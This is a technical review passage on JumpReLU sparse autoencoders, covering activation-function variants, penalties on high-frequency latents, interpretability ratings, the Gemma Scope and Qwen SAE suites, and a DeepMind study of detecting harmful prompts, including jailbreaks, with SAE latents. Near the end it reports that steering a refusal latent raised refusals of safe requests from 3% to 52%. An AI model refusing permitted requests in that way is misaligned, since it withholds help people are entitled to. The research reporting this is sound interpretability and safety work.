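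SAEs trained on a Pythia-1B model with random weights scored higher on targeted probe perturbation than SAEs trained on the real model. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the classifiers start from a lower accuracy on the random model, so the scores can't be compared. For the same reason, a score on this test isn't enough to show that an SAE has found something the model learned.

### Replacing the threshold with a learned curve

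Above its threshold, a JumpReLU returns the pre-activation unchanged, which may not be the best activation for minimising the error. Suppose the best activation averages 1.1 on tokens where a latent's pre-activation is 1.0, and 1.9 on tokens where it is 2.0. Rescaling the latent can't correct both errors, because the first activation should rise and the second should fall. A curve that maps 1.0 to 1.1 and 2.0 to 1.9 would correct both and reduce the squared error by about 0.01 each time.

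Yin and colleagues learn a single activation function for all latents in their Rational SAE. The function is a ratio of two polynomials followed by a ReLU, and it adds only 20 parameters to the SAE. A shared function can't jump at a different point for each latent, so they first divide each latent's pre-activation by its threshold and multiply its decoder column by the same threshold. This puts every threshold at 1 without changing the SAE's reconstructions.

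They prove that the best Rational SAE is never worse than the best ReLU SAE at the same average L0, because the curve can reproduce a ReLU exactly. For JumpReLU they prove, under extra assumptions, that some Rational SAE with the same decoder and the same average L0 of $k$ satisfies

$$\text{error}_{\text{JumpReLU}} - \text{error}_{\text{Rational}} \;\ge\; g\,k - \varepsilon$$

where $g$ is a positive constant and $\varepsilon$ can be as small as one likes. The total gain grows with $k$ because each active latent contributes a small correction, as in the example. For TopK the bound is $gk - c\sqrt{k} - \varepsilon$. The extra term is the cost of replacing TopK's fixed count with a common threshold, so the theorem guarantees a gain only when $k$ is large enough.

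The theorem depends on the assumption that a latent's pre-activation still predicts part of the reconstruction error after the best rescaling. If the best activation always equals the pre-activation on average, the curve has no systematic error to correct. The theorem shows that removing such an error helps, but not that trained JumpReLU SAEs have much of it. It also concerns the best possible Rational SAE, which training may not find.

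The experiments suggest there is little to correct. Yin and colleagues started from existing SAEs, fitted the curve to each one's activation function, and then trained all the parameters on another 20.5 million tokens while holding L0 near its original value. For a JumpReLU SAE on Pythia-160M, the squared error fell by 5%, from 0.60 to 0.57 on the scale used above. On Gemma 2 2B it fell from 0.468 to 0.464, a change smaller than the standard deviation of 0.007 across three runs, and delta LM loss stayed at 0.016. When they started from a ReLU SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the gain was 69%.

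A control separated the curve from the extra training. Yin and colleagues repeated the procedure on the three SAEs in the earlier table, this time freezing the curve and training only the encoder and decoder:

| Starting SAE | Original error | Curve frozen | Curve trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 2.60 | 2.54 | 1.69 |
| JumpReLU | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| TopK | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.24 |

For JumpReLU, the trained curve removed 0.02 more than the control did, while using two more latents per token. Delta LM loss started and ended at 0.116.

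The measured gain also did not grow with L0, although the formula might suggest it would. At an L0 near 640, JumpReLU SAEs with 4,096 and 16,384 latents showed no gain. One with 65,536 latents improved by 50%, but this was the badly trained SAE that used 1.7% of its latents. These results don't contradict the theorem, which allows $g$ to differ between SAEs. Yin and colleagues call the agreement with their theory only qualitative.

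Yin and colleagues' most informative result for JumpReLU may be that, in their ReLU SAEs, training bent the activation curve into a smooth jump near zero. They had not built a threshold into these SAEs, yet gradient descent moved towards one. This is good evidence that most of the benefit comes from having a jump, and that the shape above it matters much less.

### Latents that can be negative

Another extension, the two-sided JumpReLU, returns its input if the input is above a positive threshold or below a negative one, and zero otherwise. One latent can then add its decoder column to the reconstruction or subtract it, whereas an ordinary JumpReLU SAE needs two latents with opposite columns to do both. An active latent adds one to L0 whatever its sign, so the two-sided version has twice as many directions available at the same width and L0.

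Hu and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs and a two-sided version, along with ReLU, TopK and AbsTopK SAEs. AbsTopK keeps the K largest values by absolute size. On Wikipedia text, averaged over six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was 0.11 for TopK with K = 50, 0.05 for JumpReLU and 0.03 for the two-sided version. The two-sided SAEs had the lowest FVU in all eight combinations of model and dataset, including those with two image generators.

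The comparison doesn't show which design is better at equal sparsity. The main results fix K for TopK but give no L0 for the threshold designs, and more active latents would lower the FVU of any of these designs. Hu and colleagues also score "stability", which measures whether the latents' directions remain distinguishable. Stability requires the overlap between directions to be below $1/(2K - 1)$, where $K$ is the number of active latents. For 50 active latents, this limit is about 0.01. JumpReLU scored between 64 and 98 out of 100 and the two-sided version stayed above 98, but the score also depends on L0.

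Wieciech and colleagues controlled for the number of directions by giving their two-sided Gated SAE half as many latents as an ordinary Gated SAE. They tested three sites in each of two models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. In three of the six cases, the half-width SAE reconstructed at least as well as the ordinary one across the full L0 range. In the other three, the share of variance it explained was at most 0.025 lower.

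This result is weaker support for negative activations than it appears, because many of the ordinary Gated SAE's latents were dead. On the MLP output of SmolLM3-3B, at an L0 of about 121, 83.5% of the ordinary SAE's 32,768 latents were dead, leaving about 5,400, while almost all of the half-width SAE's 16,384 latents were in use. Dead latents are much less of a problem in well-trained JumpReLU SAEs, which Wieciech and colleagues did not use as a main baseline. Their result therefore doesn't show that two-sided latents would beat JumpReLU.

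They also tested whether the positive and negative sides of a latent mean opposite things, such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". In a blinded review, opposites that a person could name were rare in their SAE and in every baseline. A two-sided latent may often store two unrelated features, which saves parameters but makes the latent harder to describe. Signed latents did better when used to edit the model. Changing a single signed latent in either direction moved the model's behaviour both ways, while pairs of supposedly opposite one-sided latents did not.

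## Interpretability ratings and latents that fire on many tokens

In two rating studies from 2024, JumpReLU latents were about as easy to interpret as TopK and Gated latents. Both studies sampled latents at random, so they provide almost no information about the few that are active on more than 10% of tokens. These high-frequency latents are more common in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs than in Gated SAEs, and are often hard to interpret. DeepMind found that an extra penalty removes most of them, but other experiments suggest that many represent something the model uses.

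### Two rating studies

For the human study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose 81 SAEs, covering each design at three sites, three layers and three levels of sparsity. Five raters each judged one latent from every SAE, in random order and without knowing which design they were rating. They saw examples from the latent's whole range of activations, said whether it responded mostly to one thing ("yes", "maybe" or "no"), and described it briefly if they could. This produced 405 ratings, or 135 per design. The three designs received similar shares of each answer.

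With 135 ratings, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points for a share near 50% and about 12 for a difference between two designs. A large difference in interpretability is therefore unlikely, but the study could easily miss a difference of five or ten points. Five ratings per SAE are too few to compare individual SAEs.

The automated study covered 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. The team showed Gemini Flash, a Google language model, text that activated a latent to different degrees, with the activations given as whole numbers from 0 to 10. Gemini Flash wrote a description of the latent, then used it to predict the latent's activation on every token of the same text, with the true values hidden. The score was the linear correlation between the predicted and true activations.

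The mean correlation was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for Gated SAEs, and apparently slightly higher still for TopK. Scores varied far more within each design than between designs, and each design's average combined SAEs with very different sparsities, so these small differences don't reliably show which of two particular SAEs has clearer latents.

The team also scored a JumpReLU SAE with random weights. Its correlations were much lower than those of the trained SAEs, but their mean was clearly above zero. This is probably because a model's activation depends heavily on the current token, so even a random direction gives high values for some words and low values for others, and a description can partly capture that pattern. A moderate score is therefore weak evidence that a latent represents a feature of the model.

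Testing a description on the text that produced it also inflates the score. Suppose a latent is active on both rivers and bank loans, but the selected text mentions only rivers. The description "rivers" would score well, although it misses bank loans. This flaw affects all three designs, so it distorts the absolute scores more than the comparison between designs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues add that they don't know how closely either kind of rating reflects how useful latents are in practice.

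### How often latents are active

Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted how often each latent was active on the same roughly 10 million tokens they used to identify dead latents. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs consistently had more high-frequency latents than Gated SAEs, though the number fell close to zero in the sparsest SAEs. JumpReLU SAEs had about as many as TopK SAEs, or fewer.

However, with a cut-off of 1% of tokens instead of 10%, Gated SAEs had about as many frequent latents as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more at high L0. In SAEs with an L0 of about 70, the JumpReLU and TopK frequency histograms had a small separate peak of very frequent latents. The Gated histogram lacked this peak but had more latents that fired on 1% to 10% of tokens.

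Even in the SAEs with the highest L0, fewer than 0.06% of latents were active on more than 10% of tokens. That is at most 79 out of 131,000, so a random sample of 135 latents has less than an 8% chance of including any of them. Raters in the human study could therefore find JumpReLU latents as interpretable as Gated ones even if every high-frequency latent were meaningless.

But a small group of latents can account for much of what a user sees on a given token. If 70 latents are each active on 20% of tokens, then on average 14 of them are active on each token. In an SAE with an L0 of 70, that is a fifth of the active latents.

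### Why an L0 penalty tolerates them

The average L0 is the sum, over all latents, of the share of tokens on which each is active, so it doesn't depend on how that activity is distributed among the latents. One latent active on 20% of tokens adds 0.2 to L0, as much as 400 latents that are each active on 0.05%. Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith attribute high-frequency latents to this in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (DeepMind, 2025). If such a latent helps the reconstruction, an L0 penalty does too little to make it fire less often. They note that the same argument applies to TopK, which also limits only the number of active latents.

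A latent that is often strongly active also tends to reduce the error by much more than its L0 penalty, which doesn't depend on the size of the activation. With λ at 0.0006, an activation of 0.1 can reduce the squared error by 0.01, about 17 times the penalty.

A reader of *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs* asked whether the high-frequency latents came from the JumpReLU function or from the L0 penalty. Gated SAEs have an equivalent encoder but use an L1 penalty, and they have fewer of these latents, which suggests that the L0 penalty is the cause. This evidence is indirect because the two designs also differ in other parts of their training.

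The original penalty trains only the thresholds, which may also matter. If a latent is active on a third of all tokens, the penalty can raise its threshold but can't change its encoder direction to detect something more specific.

### DeepMind's frequency penalty

Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. The resulting penalty can be written as

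$$\lambda\sum_i \nu_i\left(1+\frac{\nu_i}{\nu_0}\right)$$

The first part is the ordinary L0 penalty. The second part equals the first when a latent's firing frequency is $\nu_0$. It is negligible for much rarer latents and dominates for much more frequent ones.

The estimator described earlier can train this penalty without any new pseudo-derivative, because $\nu_i$ is the batch average of the same step function that L0 uses. The squaring has to come after the averaging, since squaring a 0 or a 1 on a single token changes nothing. In the slope formula for the threshold, λ becomes $\lambda(1 + 2\nu_i/\nu_0)$. With $\nu_0$ = 10% and λ = 0.0006, this has the following effect on an ideal latent, whose threshold settles at the square root of the cost:

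| Share of tokens on which the latent is active | Cost of one more activation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.01λ | 0.025 |
| 1% | 1.2λ | 0.027 |
| 10% | 3λ | 0.042 |
| 30% | 7λ | 0.065 |
| 50% | 11λ | 0.081 |

If a latent fires on many tokens, its threshold rises until it no longer fires on those where it was only weakly active. The reconstruction loses those contributions, so the penalty should reduce fidelity somewhat.

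The DeepMind researchers kept the L0 term to preserve the lower part of the frequency distribution. Penalising only the squared frequency would be simpler and wouldn't need $\nu_0$, but an extra activation of a rare latent would then add almost nothing to the penalty, so rare latents would become more frequent. At a fixed L0, the squared penalty amounts to minimising the variance of the frequencies, so it pushes all latents towards the same frequency.

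They tested the penalty on SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained from scratch on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They tried two values of $\nu_0$ to suppress latents active on more than about 10% of tokens. The penalty removed the high-frequency latents and left the rest of the histogram nearly unchanged. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the standard penalty but still compared favourably with TopK and Gated SAEs. This partly addresses the earlier concern that JumpReLU's lead over Gated SAEs depended on these latents.

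In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues used an aggressive version of the penalty to eliminate every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. Their training also updates only the thresholds for sparsity, so removing high-frequency latents doesn't require a sparsity gradient to the encoder, even if the lack of one helps them form.

### The effect on interpretability

Removing 79 of 131,000 latents barely changes an average over latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore also weight each latent's score by how often it fires, which gives the average score of the latents that fire on a random token. They illustrate the difference with a deliberately bad SAE, in which a few latents do all the reconstruction and each of the others fires on only one pair of words.

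Suppose this SAE has 131,000 latents for activations with 3,584 coordinates. The 3,584 latents that reconstruct the activations are active on every token and score 0 for interpretability. The others score 1, and one of them is active on each token. The plain average is 0.97, while the frequency-weighted average is about 0.0003. The frequency-weighted average is more useful to someone reading the latents on a given text, but the plain average is still useful for judging a search through the whole SAE for rare concepts.

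The rating procedure was also stricter than in 2024. The language model wrote each description from examples with strong, moderate and no activation. It then estimated the latent's highest activation in each of a set of unlabelled sequences, including some where the latent was off. The score was the rank correlation between the estimated and true activations.

On the plain average, Gated and TopK SAEs scored slightly higher than the JumpReLU versions at some sparsities, but there was no clear pattern. On the weighted average, JumpReLU SAEs trained with the frequency penalty tended to score higher than standard ones, although Gated SAEs scored best at low L0. Scores generally fell as L0 rose, but with the frequency penalty they started rising again at high L0. The researchers have no good explanation for this rise. Latents that fired more often tended to score lower at every sparsity.

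These results don't show that the penalty makes the SAE easier to interpret. The researchers warn that it may split one uninterpretable latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. Such a split does lower the penalty. With $\nu_0$ = 10%, a latent active on 30% of tokens adds 1.2λ to the loss. Six latents with the same decoder direction, each active on a different 5% of tokens, add only 0.45λ in total and can give the same reconstruction. An L0 penalty would add 0.3λ in both cases.

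The researchers suspect that Gated SAEs may do the same thing, which would fit the extra Gated SAE latents that fire on 1% to 10% of tokens. One could test for splitting by looking for groups of latents with nearly parallel decoder columns, but the post reports no such test. The researchers also did not test the penalty extensively on practical tasks such as steering (changing the model's behaviour by editing latents) or probing.

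### Is the penalty aimed at the right thing?

In the discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a reader objected that the penalty is ad hoc. The reader suggested that high-frequency latents might be the axes of a subspace that the model uses on most tokens. If so, splitting them would move the SAE further from the model's own features, even if the ratings improved. The reader also asked why the spread of frequencies should matter, and said that the standard sparsity loss at least relates to the coherent goal of describing each activation briefly.

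A calculation supports this last point. If each latent is encoded separately, recording whether a latent that fires on 30% of tokens is active takes an average of 0.88 bits per token. Doing the same for 300 latents that each fire on 0.1% of tokens takes 3.4 bits, although both cases add 0.3 to L0. By this measure, a penalty that replaces frequent latents with many rare ones makes the description of an activation longer.

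The team behind the post largely accepted the objection, which the post's conclusions had anticipated. One member replied that harmful splitting was plausible and that the team was sharing an idea, not recommending a better method. Another defended ad hoc training rules, arguing that they often work well in machine learning if the evaluation measures what matters. The reader agreed but doubted that automated ratings measure what matters. This is the main weakness in the case for the penalty, because its benefit appears mostly in those ratings.

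### Evidence that high-frequency latents are real

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that most of these latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions and are never active together. SAEs trained from different random starts learned different high-frequency latents, but the latents spanned nearly the same subspace. If they were accidents of training, the subspace would probably change too.

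Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its high-frequency latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on the remainder. The new SAE learned very few high-frequency latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of rarer latents, the new SAE learned high-frequency latents again. They criticise ad hoc penalties that remove these latents, although one of them, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, co-wrote the post on the frequency penalty.

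This is good evidence that something in the activations causes high-frequency latents. It doesn't show that the model uses that subspace, because a direction with large but irrelevant variation could have the same effect. The retrained SAEs also used TopK, and layer 25 is near the end of the model, where high-frequency latents are unusually common.

Sun and colleagues measured pairing by comparing each latent with every other. For each pair, they multiplied the cosine similarity of the encoder directions by that of the decoder directions, and they took each latent's highest product as its score. For example, similarities of −0.95 and −0.98 give a product of 0.93. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The trend held for JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and for GPT-2 and Gemma.

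Pairs make sense if the model stores quantities that can be positive or negative, because an ordinary JumpReLU SAE needs two opposite latents to cover both signs. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) solves a one-dimensional case exactly: the best ordinary SAE has one latent if the quantity is rarely present and an opposite pair if it is usually present. This result also explains why high-frequency latents are never active on more than half of all tokens. According to the same paper, the pairs disappear with an activation function that allows negative values.

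Sun and colleagues then studied what the latents represent, mainly in Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. A model needs this information on every token, so a latent representing it would be expected to fire often. At layer 25, about a fifth of the high-frequency latents raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter.

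About 40% of the high-frequency latents at layer 25 read substantially from directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. When Sun and colleagues removed the information along one such latent's direction, the entropy of the model's predictions (a measure of their uncertainty) changed much more than for randomly chosen latents. This is the best evidence that the model uses a high-frequency latent. The effect shrank considerably when they froze the final rescaling of the activations, which suggests that the model uses this direction to control its confidence through the rescaling. Other latents in the same group had almost no effect.

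Some high-frequency latents may get poor ratings because their meaning depends on context. In one text, a pair of latents at layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about casinos from a search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model towards one side of a pair and asked another language model to judge whether the resulting text matched that side's earlier examples. For the 11 pairs where this worked best, the judging model was unsure in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

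No fixed description would fit such a latent, so it would get a low automated rating even if the model relied on it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't prove the latents work this way. The latents may have a general meaning that nobody has recognised, and the figures cover only the most successful pairs.

Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the high-frequency latents. They think some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of rare features, which a penalty could reasonably target. Even where the subspace is real, the individual latents may not match the model's directions, because latents that are often active together can reconstruct the same subspace using many sets of axes. This would explain why the latents changed between random starts while the subspace did not. Sun and colleagues suggest future SAEs could reserve separate capacity for such a subspace,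 so the sparse latents wouldn't have to represent it.

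## Gemma Scope and later released suites

Training a JumpReLU SAE with 131,000 latents on 8 billion tokens takes about a day on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, at the speed DeepMind reported. Studying a whole language model takes hundreds of SAEs, which few researchers outside industry can afford to train. At the end of July 2024, DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of this kind for its Gemma 2 models. All of its SAEs use JumpReLU, and several later suites followed its example.

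### Why DeepMind chose JumpReLU

Lieberum and colleagues say they chose JumpReLU for Gemma Scope because it had shown a slightly better trade-off between sparsity and fidelity than other designs, and because it lets the number of active latents vary between tokens, which TopK does not.

The first reason for choosing JumpReLU, better performance, rests on DeepMind's own comparison in *Jumping Ahead*, where its lead over TopK was small. SAEBench later found that TopK performed better at low L0. The second reason, that the number of active latents can vary between tokens, favors JumpReLU over TopK but not over Gated or BatchTopK SAEs, which also allow this. Familiarity may also have contributed, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan both developed JumpReLU and led the training of Gemma Scope's SAEs.

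### What the release contains

The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents between them. DeepMind trained most of them at several levels of sparsity, which brings the total to more than 2,000.

| Language model | Every layer, all three sites | Selected layers, residual stream only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,000 and 65,000 latents | up to 1 million latents |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16,000 and 131,000 latents | up to 1 million latents |
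| Gemma 2 27B | none | 131,000 latents at three layers |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | none | 16,000 and 131,000 latents at three layers |

Gemma Scope includes SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. DeepMind trained the narrowest SAEs on 4 billion tokens, the widest on 16 billion and the rest on 8 billion. The project used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute.

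DeepMind also saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 million gigabytes) of activations to disk. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than running the language model again to regenerate them. The original JumpReLU loss needs a separate training run for each value of λ, so with saved activations DeepMind could try many values without rerunning the language model each time.

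### What one recipe across many sites can show

Gemma Scope is the best evidence that JumpReLU's settings transfer, because the same settings worked with very different amounts of data per latent. By the earlier rough estimate, at an L0 of 70 an average threshold would get about 170,000 informative tokens in a 16,000-latent SAE and about 10,000 in a million-latent one. Wider SAEs still reconstructed better at a given sparsity, so having less data per threshold did not obviously hurt them.

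A given sparsity coefficient λ also produced about the same L0 at different widths. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, SAEs with 16,000 to 524,000 latents all had an L0 of about 50 when λ was 0.0006. Researchers can therefore estimate the L0 that a given λ will produce in a wide SAE by first training a narrow one, which takes less compute.

Differences in quality between sites are harder to interpret. Delta LM loss was consistently higher for the residual stream than for attention and MLP outputs, while FVU was similar. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that this is because all later layers depend on the residual stream, whereas a single attention or MLP output is only a small part of it. The higher loss is therefore not a sign that the recipe works less well on the residual stream.

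If a Gemma Scope SAE reconstructs one layer poorly, the layer may be difficult for any SAE, or the shared training settings may suit it badly. Gemma Scope alone can't distinguish these explanations. It shows that one JumpReLU recipe works acceptably in hundreds of places, but not that JumpReLU was the best choice in any of them. A second suite with the same widths, data and sites, but trained with TopK or BatchTopK, would make comparisons between layers much more informative.

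### What changed in Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025 DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which covers all five sizes of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues kept most of the old settings but changed the training in several ways:

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | λ for each active latent | quadratic, around a target L0 |
| Extra penalty on frequent latents | no | yes |
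| Matryoshka training | no | yes |
| Warm-up of λ | 10,000 steps | 50,000 steps |
| SAEs for chat models | trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts | finetuned on the model's own responses |

McDougall and colleagues repeat the claim that JumpReLU slightly improves the trade-off. They also give a new reason for choosing it, which is that its pseudo-gradient can train the frequency penalty as well as the L0 penalty.

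The longer warm-up is probably connected to the quadratic penalty. With DeepMind's starting threshold, nearly half of the latents are active at first, or about 125,000 in an SAE with 262,000. For a target L0 of 100, activating one more latent then adds about 5,000λ to the loss under the printed formula, compared with λ under the original loss. Raising λ slowly gives the latents some time to learn before the penalty becomes too strong.

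Matryoshka training and the frequency penalty may partly conflict. Matryoshka training favours general latents in the first group, which tend to fire often. In the SAEs for Gemma 3 1B, early latents did fire more often than later ones. But the frequency penalty discourages any latent from firing on more than 10% of tokens, so a feature present on 30% of tokens would probably have to be split between several latents or only partly represented.

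The evaluation does not settle whether the new recipe is better. McDougall and colleagues present most results as plots, with few numbers in the text. The clearest result is that no latents exceeded the 10% limit when they ran the residual-stream SAEs on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Increasing the number of active latents or the width improved fidelity and had little effect on automated interpretability scores, though latents that fired more often scored slightly lower. They report no run with the old recipe on Gemma 3, so one can't tell which changes helped. They also don't report absorption scores, although reducing absorption is a main reason to use Matryoshka training, and they list that training's effect on feature splitting as an open question.

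They also finetuned a few SAEs to preserve the language model's predictions. The loss combines the squared reconstruction error (MSE) with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the predictions move when the reconstruction replaces the activation:

$$\frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL} + 10^{-8}}$$

The factor α rescales the KL term to the size of the reconstruction error, so β sets the relative weight of the two terms. If the reconstruction error is 0.2 and the KL divergence is 0.05, α is 4, and with β = 1 both terms contribute 0.2. Training treats α as a constant when computing gradients. The printed loss has no sparsity term. If DeepMind used it unchanged to train the thresholds, they could fall and raise L0, which would not happen in a TopK SAE.

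### JumpReLU in use, BatchTopK in training

Gemma Scope 2 also includes models that span several layers. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads the input of one layer's MLP and helps reconstruct the outputs of that MLP and later ones. Anthropic introduced this design and also uses JumpReLU in it. DeepMind trained cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest Gemma 3 models and found that they generally explained a prediction with fewer latents than separate transcoders for each layer did.

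McDougall and colleagues say they typically train multi-layer models and transcoders with BatchTopK and then convert them to JumpReLU. BatchTopK fixes the number of active latents in a batch, so the software can prepare efficient sparse operations of a known size for Google's chips. With JumpReLU, the number of active latents changes from batch to batch, and DeepMind found no benefit from extending its code for sparse operations to JumpReLU at the scale it was using.

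The conversion from BatchTopK to JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold that reproduces how often the latent was active during training. If BatchTopK kept a latent on 0.1% of tokens, the threshold would be the value that its pre-activation exceeds on 0.1% of tokens. The result has the same form as an ordinary JumpReLU SAE, but its thresholds were not trained with an L0 penalty or pseudo-gradients. The activation function named in a release is therefore not enough to identify the training method.

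When latents are spread over many chips, DeepMind's implementation of BatchTopK has each chip select its share of the largest activations separately. A chip with many strong activations for a batch therefore discards some that are larger than those another chip keeps. JumpReLU avoids this problem because each latent needs only its own threshold.

### Released fidelity scores and dominant directions

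A suite's published FVU can make its SAEs seem much better at reconstructing ordinary content than they are. Delisle and Tan measured how well released SAEs reconstruct activations outside the single direction with the most variance. In Gemma Scope 2, the FVU outside that direction was typically 2.1 times the total FVU. At that ratio, an SAE with a total FVU of 0.10 would leave about 21% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. In the original Gemma Scope, the two scores were nearly equal.

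Both suites use JumpReLU, so the activation function does not explain the difference. If an SAE reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly, a ratio of 2.1 means this direction accounts for about 52% of the variance. The difference probably depends mainly on the language model's activations and which tokens the evaluation includes.

In other models, a dominant direction also made the most influential latents hard to reproduce. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the language model's loss rose when they set each one to zero, then looked for the top 50 in an SAE trained from a different random initialization. In Pythia-1.4B, only 12% of the top 50 latents from JumpReLU SAEs reappeared, compared with 98.5% for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. In Gemma 2 2B, 76% of the top 50 from JumpReLU SAEs reappeared.

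Delisle and Tan attribute this to the many ways several latents can reconstruct one direction while their other components cancel. An L1 penalty discourages such combinations because badly aligned latents need larger activations. But they describe their JumpReLU thresholds as "scheduled", so the result may not apply to thresholds trained with an L0 penalty. That penalty would add λ for every extra latent used to reconstruct the direction, which should at least discourage these combinations.

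### Two suites for Qwen models

Two groups released suites for Alibaba's Qwen models within about a month of each other in 2026 and chose different activation functions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* describes JumpReLU SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It justifies the choice of JumpReLU by citing Gemma Scope's strong performance and DeepMind's claim that JumpReLU slightly improves on Gated and TopK SAEs. Its researchers ran no comparison of their own, so their choice adds no independent evidence for DeepMind's claim.

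The paper gives the original L0 penalty, but its settings better fit a penalty that aims for a target L0. It sets λ to 1 "with a target L0" of 80 or 160. In the original loss, with inputs of length 1, λ = 1 would make one active latent add as much to the loss as reconstructing none of the activation. The training also uses DeepMind's ε of 0.001, but the paper doesn't mention scaling the inputs. Without that scaling, ε indicates little about the width of the window.

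The other suite, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), comes from the Qwen team and uses TopK. It covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with K set to 50 or 100, for a total of 544 SAEs. The team gives no reason for preferring TopK, but setting L0 directly is a practical advantage when training hundreds of SAEs. The team added an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents and reports that almost all the SAEs had a negligible number of them after training.

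The Qwen team also removed activations with extreme lengths during training. These outliers occurred most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially on the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan found that, with the outliers included, the FVU outside the dominant direction was typically about 99 times the total FVU. Removing about 0.8% of activations at the layers they tested reduced the ratio to about 1.03.

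The same outliers may affect the JumpReLU suite, whose paper does not mention filtering them out. Raising the target L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed the variance explained but improved delta LM loss. This would happen if a few very large activations dominated the variance, although other causes are possible.

Both groups used their SAEs to steer the models. The JumpReLU group chose one latent linked to refusals and added its decoder direction to the activations of Qwen3-4B. On a standard test set, the refusal rate rose from 68.5% to 95% for unsafe requests, but also from 3% to 52% for safe ones. The Qwen team suppressed a latent for Chinese text to stop a model from switching languages in an English answer. Latents from both designs can therefore change behaviour, but the tasks are too different to compare the designs.

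### Medical text and short training runs

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) used DeepMind's recipe to train JumpReLU SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B on 49 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's at every sparsity level compared. Both sets of SAEs used JumpReLU, so the gain is evidence for narrower training data, not for the activation function. Gemma Scope's SAEs used the same number of latents to cover all kinds of text.

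O'Neill and colleagues kept DeepMind's learning rate and ε but used batches of 2,048 tokens, which gives only about 24,000 updates. If they also trained the logarithm of each threshold from a start of 0.001, the thresholds could have grown only about fivefold, to 0.005, whereas an ideal latent settles at 0.024 in the earlier example with λ = 0.0006. The improvement in variance explained suggests that the SAEs were still useful, but with the copied settings, their thresholds may not have had time to settle.

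### DeepMind's negative result on harmful requests

Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and other members of DeepMind's interpretability team tested in 2025 whether Gemma Scope could help detect harmful requests. They compared its latents with a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the raw activation's coordinates. They expected a classifier that used only a few latents to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less able to learn accidental features of the training data.

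The classifiers used layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and were trained on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, texts meant to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts contained a harmful request but asked only for something innocuous, such as the number of words in it. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks absent from the training data.

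The metric was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The linear probe reached 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent matched it. Classifiers with five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts, but their AUROC fell more on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

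Restricting the classifier to a few latents was only part of the problem. The team also trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. These scored 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations for familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. The SAE had evidently lost or distorted information that mattered for generalisation.

The training data was part of the cause. Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, but not on real responses from the model. Finetuning on responses improved the best single latent and reduced the reconstruction gap to 0.039, but did not close it. The problem was hard to detect from Gemma Scope's original evaluation, because SAEs trained on the base model raised the chat model's loss almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model itself.

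The team tested no TopK, Gated or ReLU SAEs on this task, so the experiment is not evidence against JumpReLU in particular. A different L0 or design might have narrowed the gap, but sparse probing scores in SAEBench differed little between designs, so changing the activation function alone would probably not have closed it. Smith and colleagues drew their conclusions about SAEs in general, and cited negative results from other groups on probing, unlearning and steering. They also cited one exception, an Anthropic study that found SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse.

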